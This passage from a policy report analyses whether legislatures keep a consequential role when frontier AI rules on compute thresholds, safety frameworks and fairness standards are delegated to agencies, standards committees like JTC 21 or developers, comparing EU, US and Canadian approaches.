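Critics can also say that "consequential" is too vague to exclude anything. Kyritsis wrote in 2020 that institutions serving democracy or efficiency might each "perform a consequential role". This earlier use does little to clarify the phrase, but it implies that a consequential role need not be dominant, since several institutions can have one at the same time.

Although "consequential" is vague, it still excludes clear cases, such as a parliament that passes one sweeping delegation and then stops legislating. Courts also use terms like "reasonable care" without an exact measure. More importantly, the argument requires an unelected body to suit its task, so a developer could not justify setting its own pathogen threshold by pointing out that parliament was legislating on taxes and schools. The vagueness matters most when an expert body suits its task well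 and parliament is active elsewhere but does little about AI. Deciding that case requires a sharper test of what makes a role consequential.

Many small delegations may also add up to a large loss. Suppose parliament makes 100 important decisions about AI a year, and each year it gives away five more of them. After ten years it makes only 50, although no single delegation took more than a tenth of the decisions it still made. Anyone who asked each time whether parliament kept most of its previous role would have approved all ten delegations. The worry has some basis in experience. Tucker thinks too much government power already lies in unelected hands, and says that the marginal lawmaker in the United States is now an unelected regulator or judge.

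The democratic thesis handles this problem better than the unitary one, at least in principle. Under tracing, all ten delegations would pass because each is authorised by a statute, whereas the democratic thesis applies to the ten taken together. But someone has to keep track of the total, and a legislature that judges each bill separately may not notice the trend. After years of delegation, it may also have too few members and staff who understand AI well enough to take a decision back.

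Tucker's rules for agencies with several missions would slow the growth of an agency's responsibilities. An agency should receive a second mission only if it is closely connected to the first, meets the same conditions and will produce materially better results when combined with it. Each mission should also have its own committee. A regulator that tests models for help with pathogens could not then take on the regulation of hiring software and copyright merely because it already employed people who understood AI. These limits would also protect the delegations worth having. *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of Tucker's book, observes that when Congress hands an agency a conflict it would rather avoid, it only moves the conflict elsewhere and damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations.

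## What makes a legislature's role consequential

The democratic thesis requires elected bodies to have a consequential role in government, but Kyritsis does not define "consequential". Political equality, the value behind the thesis, suggests a definition. Citizens have equal votes for a legislature, but those votes give them little influence if the legislature cannot affect the rules they live under. A legislature's role in a field is therefore consequential to the extent that the important rules would change reasonably soon if most of its members wanted them to.

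Nobody can directly observe whether a legislature's role is consequential, because that depends on what would happen if legislators wanted something else. Five tests, which are this report's own proposal and not Kyritsis's, provide indirect evidence.

1. Does the legislature make the essential choices?
2. Can it learn enough to judge the rules that others write?
3. Can it change those rules?
4. What happens if it does nothing?
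5. Has it ever used its powers?

A legislature affects the rules most plainly by making the essential choices itself. If it leaves them to others, it can still have considerable influence, but only if it understands the results and can change them. Its influence also depends on what happens when it does nothing, because legislatures do nothing about most subjects most of the time. Checking whether a legislature has used its powers before helps to distinguish real powers from those that exist only on paper.

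A legislature does not have to pass every test on every rule. A parliament that let an agency set the pathogen threshold could make up for it by reviewing the results each year and replacing the number when it disagreed. But if legislators cannot find out what the rules do, and the rules take effect without their involvement, a formal power to amend gives them very little control. The democratic thesis concerns government as a whole, so a poor result for one AI law is evidence about the legislature's wider role but does not settle it.

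Requiring a legislature to make the essential choices is a weaker demand than the unitary legitimation thesis, though a critic might call it the same thesis under another name. The requirement covers only the most important choices, and failing to make one of them does not make the resulting rule illegitimate. Only many such failures would breach the democratic thesis.

### The choices a parliament must make itself

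The idea of essential choices comes from German constitutional law. In the 1970s the Federal Constitutional Court developed the essential-matters doctrine, under which parliament may not leave essential decisions, especially those that affect basic rights, to ministers or officials. The more seriously a rule affects those rights, the more detail the statute must contain. In 1977, for example, the Court held that introducing sex education in schools required a decision by the legislature. One reason for the doctrine is that parliaments debate in public with the opposition present, so citizens can find out what is at stake before anyone decides.

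The closest case to frontier AI concerned a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. In 1978 the Court held that only parliament could decide whether to permit nuclear power at all. But it allowed the statute to require precautions in line with "the state of science and technology" instead of setting numerical limits that would have gone out of date. This wording obliged regulators to keep up with new knowledge. The Court added that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments undermined its basis.

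A statute against "unacceptable risk" from AI gives regulators no standard for deciding which risks are unacceptable. The nuclear statute was also open-ended, but it required regulators to apply the standard of current science. For the pathogen rule, the essential choice is how much extra danger people should accept, not the number of test attempts.

Critics in Germany have long complained that a matter is essential whenever the Court says it is. That is a serious problem for a rule that judges enforce, but less so for a test of a legislature's role, because people can apply the test without a judge. They can ask which choice in a standard would cause the most argument if citizens knew about it, and then find out who made it.

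### Four ways to decide what an AI law covers

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models are presumed to apply to a model if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Commission can change that number through a delegated act, a regulation that amends or supplements parts of a statute. Either Parliament or the Council can then stop the change by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for an extension.

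The EU treaties allow delegated acts only on "non-essential" elements of a law. The compute threshold arguably qualifies, because the legislators themselves chose to regulate the most capable models and used computing power as a rough sign of capability. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that does.

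The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the legislature tighter control. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Developers would have to take part in a government testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests. The programme's purpose is to give Congress data, and within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The bill leaves Congress to decide later how much danger is acceptable.

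The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, settles more in the statute. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is a debatable value choice. If a model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing 50,000 deaths, the expected loss is 500 lives, so a model expected to save 1,000 lives could pass. An absolute limit on risk, like those in aviation, might exclude it.

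Developers would still choose their own risk thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, would write the minimum requirements for their safety frameworks and license private verifiers. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies the Act covers, and the clause on those thresholds gives Congress no vote.

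The AI bill that Canada's government introduced in 2022 left much more to be decided later. According to Just Security, a government department would have specified by regulation, without further parliamentary deliberation, which systems were "high-impact", what counted as harm and what companies had to do.

| | EU compute threshold | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Canada's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
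| Does the legislature make the essential choices? | Mostly. It chose to regulate the most capable models and set the first figure. | It decides what the law covers and reserves the main safety rules for later. | Partly. It defines catastrophic risk and weighs it against benefits, but developers choose thresholds. | No. The government would have decided what counted as high-impact. |
| Can it learn enough to judge the rules? | It has three to six months to examine a change. | Probably. The programme exists to inform it. | Partly. It receives regular reports, including on emergency orders. | Not when it voted on the bill, because the rules did not exist. |
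| Can it change them? | Either body can block a change or revoke the power, but only the Commission can propose a new law. | Yes, subject to the president's veto. | Yes, subject to the president's veto. | Yes, by passing another statute. |
| What happens if it does nothing? | The Commission's change takes effect. | The old definition stays, and the programme ends after seven years. | The official's rules stay in force, and the law may cover fewer companies. | The government's rules take effect. |
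| Has it ever used its powers? | It amended other parts of the Act in 2026. | The bill is not law. | The bill is not law. | The bill lapsed in 2025. |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the legislature the firmest control over coverage, but if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the definition until Congress acts. The EU procedure can respond faster and still lets elected representatives stop a change. Canada's bill does worst because it combined open terms with a default that favoured the government.

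Legislators' ability to learn is the hardest thing to judge from a statute. An annual report helps only if someone in the legislature can interpret it. Just Security traces many gaps in AI law to the divide between technical experts, who study how systems fail, and lawyers, who study who is responsible when they do. It recommends that the two groups draft each provision together, since whoever writes the first version tends to set its vocabulary. Legislative staff could draft committee reports and bills the same way.

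### Taking effect unless stopped, or only if approved

Suppose an agency proposes 100 changes to AI rules. If legislators examined them all, a majority would support 90 and oppose 10, but they only have time to vote on 18 of the 90 and 2 of the 10. If changes take effect unless the legislature blocks them, the 8 unwanted changes it never votes on become law. If changes need its approval, the 72 wanted changes it never votes on fail.

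Requiring approval is therefore better only if an unwanted change does more than nine times as much harm as the loss of a wanted one. If legislators had time to vote on half the proposals, the figures would be 5 unwanted changes and 45 lost wanted ones, and the ratio would still be nine. In this simple model, a lack of time makes the choice of procedure more important but does not change which one is better. The better procedure depends on how often legislators agree with the agency and how bad each kind of mistake is.

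Letting changes take effect unless the legislature blocks them suits routine updates from an agency that legislators usually agree with, while requiring the legislature's approval suits rare changes that could do great harm. For a compute threshold, the direction of the change also matters, because raising the threshold frees some developers from safety duties and lowering it imposes duties on others. Someone who fears a catastrophe more than unnecessary paperwork would require approval to raise the threshold but let the agency lower it unless the legislature blocks the change.

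Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can raise the computing-power thresholds, but only a new statute can lower them. This is defensible because computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover more companies, including some that pose no catastrophic risk. Legislatures have also traditionally insisted on imposing new burdens themselves. However, better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take such advances into account, but allows no response except raising the threshold or leaving it unchanged.

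The European Parliament can stop a delegated act on its own, although it needs a majority of all its members, not just those voting. The US Supreme Court barred a similar arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), holding that Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel new regulations this way, but a president who supports a regulation can veto the cancellation.

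Requiring approval avoids this difficulty, because either chamber can block a new definition by not voting for it. But it may also give control to a minority. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no fast-track procedure for the joint resolution, so under the Senate's usual rules 41 of the 100 senators could block a definition that most members of both chambers wanted by preventing a vote on it.

Approval can also become a formality. Some British regulations need a vote in the House of Commons, and others take effect unless the House objects. After 1979, the Commons went more than four decades without rejecting either kind. Governments usually control a majority there, so even a required vote may make little practical difference.

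### Congress in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute setting general safety rules for frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and later split it up because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

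Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since begun to rewrite the Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a 2023 AI bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* One proposal would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators disagreed about how far to go, and the talks had stalled by late September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote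 would have to wait until after the election.

The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the next House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, and a voter worried about electricity prices near a data centre may have no view on pathogen tests. The poll therefore shows that voters want attention to AI, but it doesn't show which frontier standards they want.

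The new Democratic majority will still need Republican votes. Ending Senate debate on most bills takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats have. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* notes that President Trump has repeatedly said AI needs little regulation.

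Democrats also have to agree among themselves. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on what a final bill should include. Legislators had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate should create a new committee on AI. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel in the House to protect their own jurisdictions.

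### A legislature that cannot pass a law

One could argue that Congress has a consequential role in frontier AI even while it passes no law. A divided country elected a divided Congress, and the Constitution deliberately makes laws hard to pass. Developers may also behave more carefully because they fear what Congress could do.

Other people make the rules while Congress fails to agree. In September 2026 the president and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety, and developers still set their own thresholds. If most legislators want different rules but cannot enact them, citizens' equal votes for Congress have little effect on the rules they get. Those who make the rules also fear Congress less if they stop expecting it to act.

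A recorded vote is the best way to tell whether a legislature made a decision or failed to make one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote produced no new AI rules, but the Senate still exercised its role by considering a proposal and rejecting it. When a bill expires in committee, it is much harder to tell what a majority wanted.

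Congress's current silence is somewhere in between. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats sent a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had said that AI legislation could not be rushed. The letter shows that many members wanted a vote and could not get one, but the 107 signers were about a quarter of the House, so it does not prove that the leadership thwarted a majority.

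Some of the difficulty may come from how Congress informs itself. In 2023 Senate leader Chuck Schumer organised nine closed meetings on AI, and the Senate published no comprehensive record of them. According to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), technology executives had extraordinary access to senators at these meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed. They had objected to the meetings at the time, and Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations, so the cause of the failure is uncertain. But closed briefings clearly make it harder for outsiders to correct what legislators hear.

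By the five tests, Congress now has a small role in frontier standards. It has made few of the essential choices, and its inaction leaves them to developers and the president. This does not show that the United States breaches the democratic thesis, since Congress still decides taxes, spending and much else, and may set new limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill. The midterms also suggest that voters' views on AI can help change who sits in Congress. If the new Congress also fails to bring a frontier bill to a vote, it will be much harder to argue that Congress is only delaying a decision.

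### Blocking state laws without replacing them

Congress can also affect AI rules through pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. State legislatures are elected too, so their role also matters under the democratic thesis. If Congress replaces a state rule with its own, power moves from one elected body to another, but if it blocks the rule without replacing it, it usually leaves the matter to developers.

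Congress can legitimately decide to block state regulation without replacing it. When it deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating fares and routes because it had decided that competition should determine them, and state rules would have defeated that decision. A ban on state AI laws would be comparable if Congress had openly decided that developers should choose how much danger the public must accept. If Congress only wanted more time to think, it would be leaving that essential choice unmade and preventing willing state legislatures from making it.

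The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes Broadband Breakfast's December panel, where industry representative Matt Schruers argued that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for small companies. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's complaint is a good reason to have one national rule, but it does not justify having no rule.

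The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state AI laws and create federal duties in their place. Its original version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as ones the Act would pre-empt. There could still be a gap before the federal duties take effect, because officials would have 180 days to write the minimum rules and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill overall, asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

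Trahan's November outline would instead set a federal floor. The Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This leaves elected bodies the most room to legislate, although someone would have to decide whether a law with stricter audits and looser reporting counts as more protective. Companies would also still face some of the differences between state laws that pre-emption was supposed to remove.

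Executive attempts to block state laws raise a different problem. Five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The White House also wrote to a Utah senator in February that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI safety bill. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but later died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

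Congress is not exercising its role in any of this. Using grants and litigation to seek much of what the Senate had just refused to enact is hard to reconcile with the duty to respect the legislature's role, even though the president's order does not by itself cancel any state law and the Senate vote did not forbid lawsuits.

### Powers that nobody uses

A legislature's unused power to object can count as consequential, but only if there is other evidence that it affects what regulators do. Suppose the Commission changes the EU's compute threshold five times and Parliament never objects. Parliament may have paid no attention, or the Commission may have avoided proposing anything it expected Parliament to reject. The record of objections would be the same in both cases.

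Evidence that Parliament's role is consequential could include drafts that the Commission changed after members complained, or hearings in which members questioned the figures. Parliament's use of its power to reject Commission rules in other areas is also evidence. In 2016 it rejected rules on information sheets for retail investors, and the Commission had to revise them. Officials who propose a new compute threshold therefore have some reason to take an objection seriously.

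A legislature's power can go almost unused for years and then matter a great deal. The US Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel one regulation between 1996 and 2016, then cancelled 16 in 2017 and 2018. But a new president who wanted to undo the previous administration's rules supported those 16 cancellations, so they provide little evidence about whether Congress could stop an AI regulation that the sitting president favoured.

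An expiry date makes it easier to check whether a legislature is paying attention. The Commission's power over the compute threshold renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it can continue without review. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A distracted Congress might let a useful programme lapse, which is a real danger when the programme deals with catastrophic risk. A longer period, or a guaranteed vote before the deadline, would reduce that danger while still requiring legislators to decide whether to continue the programme.

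## Standards written by expert bodies

Even an attentive legislature leaves most of a standard's detail to others, often experts. Kyritsis holds that the design of an unelected state institution must suit its task, and this condition can reasonably be extended to these experts. They usually claim to be knowledgeable and impartial. A body can be one without the other, and neither quality helps much in deciding how much danger or unfairness people should accept.

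### How Europe's AI standards committee works

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. It writes the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. Systems that meet these standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act. If the Commission also requests standards for frontier models, JTC 21 will be an obvious candidate to write them.

Experts in five working groups draft the texts and try to reach consensus. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, appoint the experts and cast the votes. Each body decides its position in a national "mirror committee". When a draft is ready, anyone may comment on it in a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote. A draft passes only if enough national bodies support it and their countries contain enough of the total population. A second, formal vote normally follows.

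The European Commission told a European Ombudsman inquiry in February 2026 that seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They explain the Act and point out where drafts depart from it, but they do not draft or vote. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and decides whether to publish its reference. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection to that decision, and the Commission itself decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

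The national bodies sometimes reject a draft. The quality-management standard whose reference the Commission announced in October 2026 had failed its enquiry vote in January because too few national bodies supported it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The draft drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

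However, the rush to finish has weakened this check. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them. They also let a standard that passes its enquiry skip the formal vote, and left any comments from the enquiry for the next version. A standard could therefore gain legal effect with a flaw that someone had pointed out during the enquiry.

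### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. The Commission says that even its officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the committee's membership. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others described as members in posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people they found, 78 (55%) worked for companies or consultancies, with 54 at companies and 24 at consultancies. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 (16%), and civil society for 13 (9%). Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

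The researchers acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that they could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to expect bias in who reported belonging to the committee, but there may be some, because consultants can win clients by advertising committee work on LinkedIn, while civil servants gain little from doing so.

JTC 21 ran its own survey in spring 2025, and 146 of the 195 eligible participants replied. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A few months earlier, in January, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still had a majority.

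The two counts may conflict less than they appear. Companies alone account for 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, so industry has a majority there only if consultants count as industry. Some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the survey, and 49 people also did not reply to it. At most 72 of the 146 who replied were from industry, but if all 49 others were too, industry would have 121 of the 195 places, or 62%. Nobody outside the committee can settle the matter while members' employers remain secret.

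A headcount also misses some of the ways large companies gain influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that seemingly independent speakers from seven countries had turned out to share a line manager. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch mirror committee, and civil society supplied 2 of 89 on the British one. An officer on another national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards, so an organisation that can pay for someone's time has a large advantage.

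Since 2022, EU law has reserved decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national standards bodies. Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* that the Commission worried that some multinationals had gained more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. The rule removes companies' direct votes, but it makes the mirror committees more important, and companies are well represented there too. Many national standards bodies are private associations, so elected governments do not cast their votes.

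### A committee designed for knowledge

The Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise. Many tasks do, such as deciding which events a system must log so that investigators can later work out why it failed. But experts in standards do not always know much about AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that most members of SC 42, the international AI standards committee, lack deep technical expertise compared with staff at government AI safety institutes. The paper does not assess JTC 21, but some people sit on both committees. Ho-Dac notes that the great majority of JTC 21's stakeholders represent the AI industry and have technical backgrounds, which do not qualify them to judge what counts as discrimination.

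The committee's design does not make it impartial. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply to the committee the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. Accepting members with conflicts of interest is reasonable for a committee that pools engineering knowledge, but it means the public needs another source of impartiality.

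A dispute over the meaning of "risk" delayed work on quality management by more than a year. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt the standard, and that its definition would have let firms weigh human rights against profit. The Commission eventually ruled the international standard unsuitable. It could do so because the definition contradicted the Act, and it would have had much weaker grounds if the Act had left the meaning of the word open.

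### Whether a committee can settle questions of rights

Critics say that the Act leaves many such questions open. JTC 21's draft on risk management sets out methods for deciding whether a system achieves "an acceptable level of risk", including risk to fundamental rights. Another draft deals with bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, describe a dilemma that earlier commentators had raised. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, but if they wait for people with opposed interests to agree, they may never get an answer. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepts that private bodies can settle technical details, but not that they should make decisions about fundamental rights.

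The usual defence of expert-written standards is that legislators set the aims and experts work out how to achieve them. Davis and Schmidt acknowledge that this division lets legislators keep the statute general while experts deal with fast-moving technology, and that it gives companies more certainty about what the law requires. The Commission also checks the resulting standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026 and described the Commission's review of standards as meaningful (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But her decision was about whether the Commission had run the process properly, and it leaves open whether a private committee should be answering these questions at all.

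The defence requires an aim clear enough to determine the means. Suppose an employer uses AI to choose whom to interview from two groups of 100 applicants. The tool invites 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Qualified applicants invited | 48 | 24 |
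| Unqualified applicants invited | 4 | 7 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 52% | 31% |
| Share of those invited who are qualified | 92% | 77% |

The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because a qualified applicant has the same chance of an invitation in either group. But it looks unfair if fairness means similar invitation rates, because Group B's rate is only 60% of Group A's. The American guidelines of 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 80% without inviting fewer people from Group A, the employer would have to invite 11 more from Group B. Only 6 qualified applicants in Group B remain uninvited, so at least 5 of the 11 would be unqualified, and the error rates would no longer be equal.

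A statistician can prove that no useful tool will equalise both error rates and invitation rates while the groups differ in qualifications, but the proof does not show which to equalise. That depends partly on whether past discrimination caused the difference, and on who should bear the burden of correcting it. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for bias and take "appropriate" measures against it, which does not settle the choice either.

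Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is difficult to do both. If JTC 21 names one measure of fairness and a threshold, it interprets the word "appropriate", but if it tells each provider to choose a measure and document the choice, it leaves the interpretation to the provider. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to prescribe processes more than outcomes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

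Safety thresholds raise the same problem, because if a statute requires only that risk be "acceptable", experts must weigh missed dangers against needless delays. The defence therefore works for event logs and many test methods, but not for the thresholds that critics care about most.

### Repairs to the standards bodies

Funded seats for civil society mainly increase participation. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting. According to the Commission, the EU gives them a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards. They have real influence in JTC 21, where the small-business organisation, for example, leads the working group on risk management. But they cannot vote, and the Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process still hold them back. National committees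 can also be hard to join. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of the 14 member states that answered had no contact point for small firms, civil society or academics who wanted to take part.

More seats, or even votes, for these groups would not give elected bodies more control. Becker's objection to the German water boards applies here too, since people with a particular stake in a decision are not the citizens as a whole. The best reason to fund these groups is that they know things the companies do not, such as how a rejected applicant would challenge a hiring tool.

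Free access to finished standards informs citizens and legislators without giving them a say. This access also comes late, because the Commission maintains that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that it must withhold them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest requires disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. Free access also threatens standards bodies' income from sales. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), the international bodies ISO and IEC have gone to court over free access.

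Specifications written by the Commission would give elected governments more control. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, who took part in the AI standards work, to divide the work between standards bodies and the Commission. Standards bodies would continue to write standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would oversee common specifications where a company's interests conflict with other people's or the subject is politically contested.

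Member states' representatives would then vote on the contested texts, and the European Parliament could question the commissioners responsible. Parliament would still have no binding veto, so elected governments would gain more than it would. The boundary between the tracks is unclear for frontier models. A pathogen threshold sets a minimum level of safety, which suggests the standards bodies should set it, but it is also bound to be politically contested.

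Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavier intervention by the Commission could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. That is a good reason for the Commission to leave purely technical standards alone, but a weaker reason to leave fairness thresholds alone, because independence from government does not make a standards committee better at choosing between values. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications for the Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

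Elected bodies would gain most from a power to stop a standard from taking legal effect. The Act already lets either the European Parliament or the Council block a change to the compute threshold, and legislators could extend that procedure to the Commission's decisions to publish references to standards. They could reserve it for standards on bias, acceptable risk and similar subjects, so they would not have to study every technical document.

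### The experts who drafted the code of practice

General-purpose models have a code of practice instead of harmonised standards, and the people who wrote it were chosen differently. In summer 2024 the AI Office invited applications, and in September it appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. It selected them for their expertise and independence, among other criteria. Most were academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and one was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

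Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals signed up to take part, and an initial consultation drew 430 submissions. The chairs published three drafts, collected comments on each, and held separate workshops with developers. In January 2025, six months before the chairs finished, Corporate Europe Observatory objected that other participants could not attend these workshops, and predicted that developers would do most of the work on the code. Meta later refused to sign the code, saying it went beyond the Act, so developers evidently did not get everything they wanted.

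The final text of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, confirmed that it was an adequate way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council did not vote on it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

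This design does more for impartiality than JTC 21's, because the public knew who the chairs were and the AI Office had checked their independence. The chairs still depended on developers for information about unreleased models and internal tests, which was the main justification for the separate workshops. They could hear this evidence without working for the developers, whereas some JTC 21 members are drafting standards their own employers will have to follow.

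The chairs' impartiality did not give them authority to set the limits of acceptable risk, and they mostly did not try to. The code requires each signatory to define its own risk tiers, explain why they are appropriate and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The chairs were right to hold back, since 13 people chosen by officials have no special claim to decide how much danger Europeans should bear. But this left the decision to the developers, who have an even weaker claim to make it.

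Legislators could put pressure on the Commission over the code's content but could not amend it. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Parliament and the Council had more control over the code's legal status. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) records that in February 2026 the Ombudsman asked why the Commission had or had not given the code "general validity" across the EU. That July, the legislators removed the Commission's power to give it that status. Elected bodies therefore decided that the code would remain voluntary, although they never voted on its thresholds.

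### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also propose having private regulators compete under government supervision. They argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation does not hold companies to what the public wants. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes, and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find better methods. The government would monitor the results, and could suspend or withdraw the licence of a regulator that fell short.

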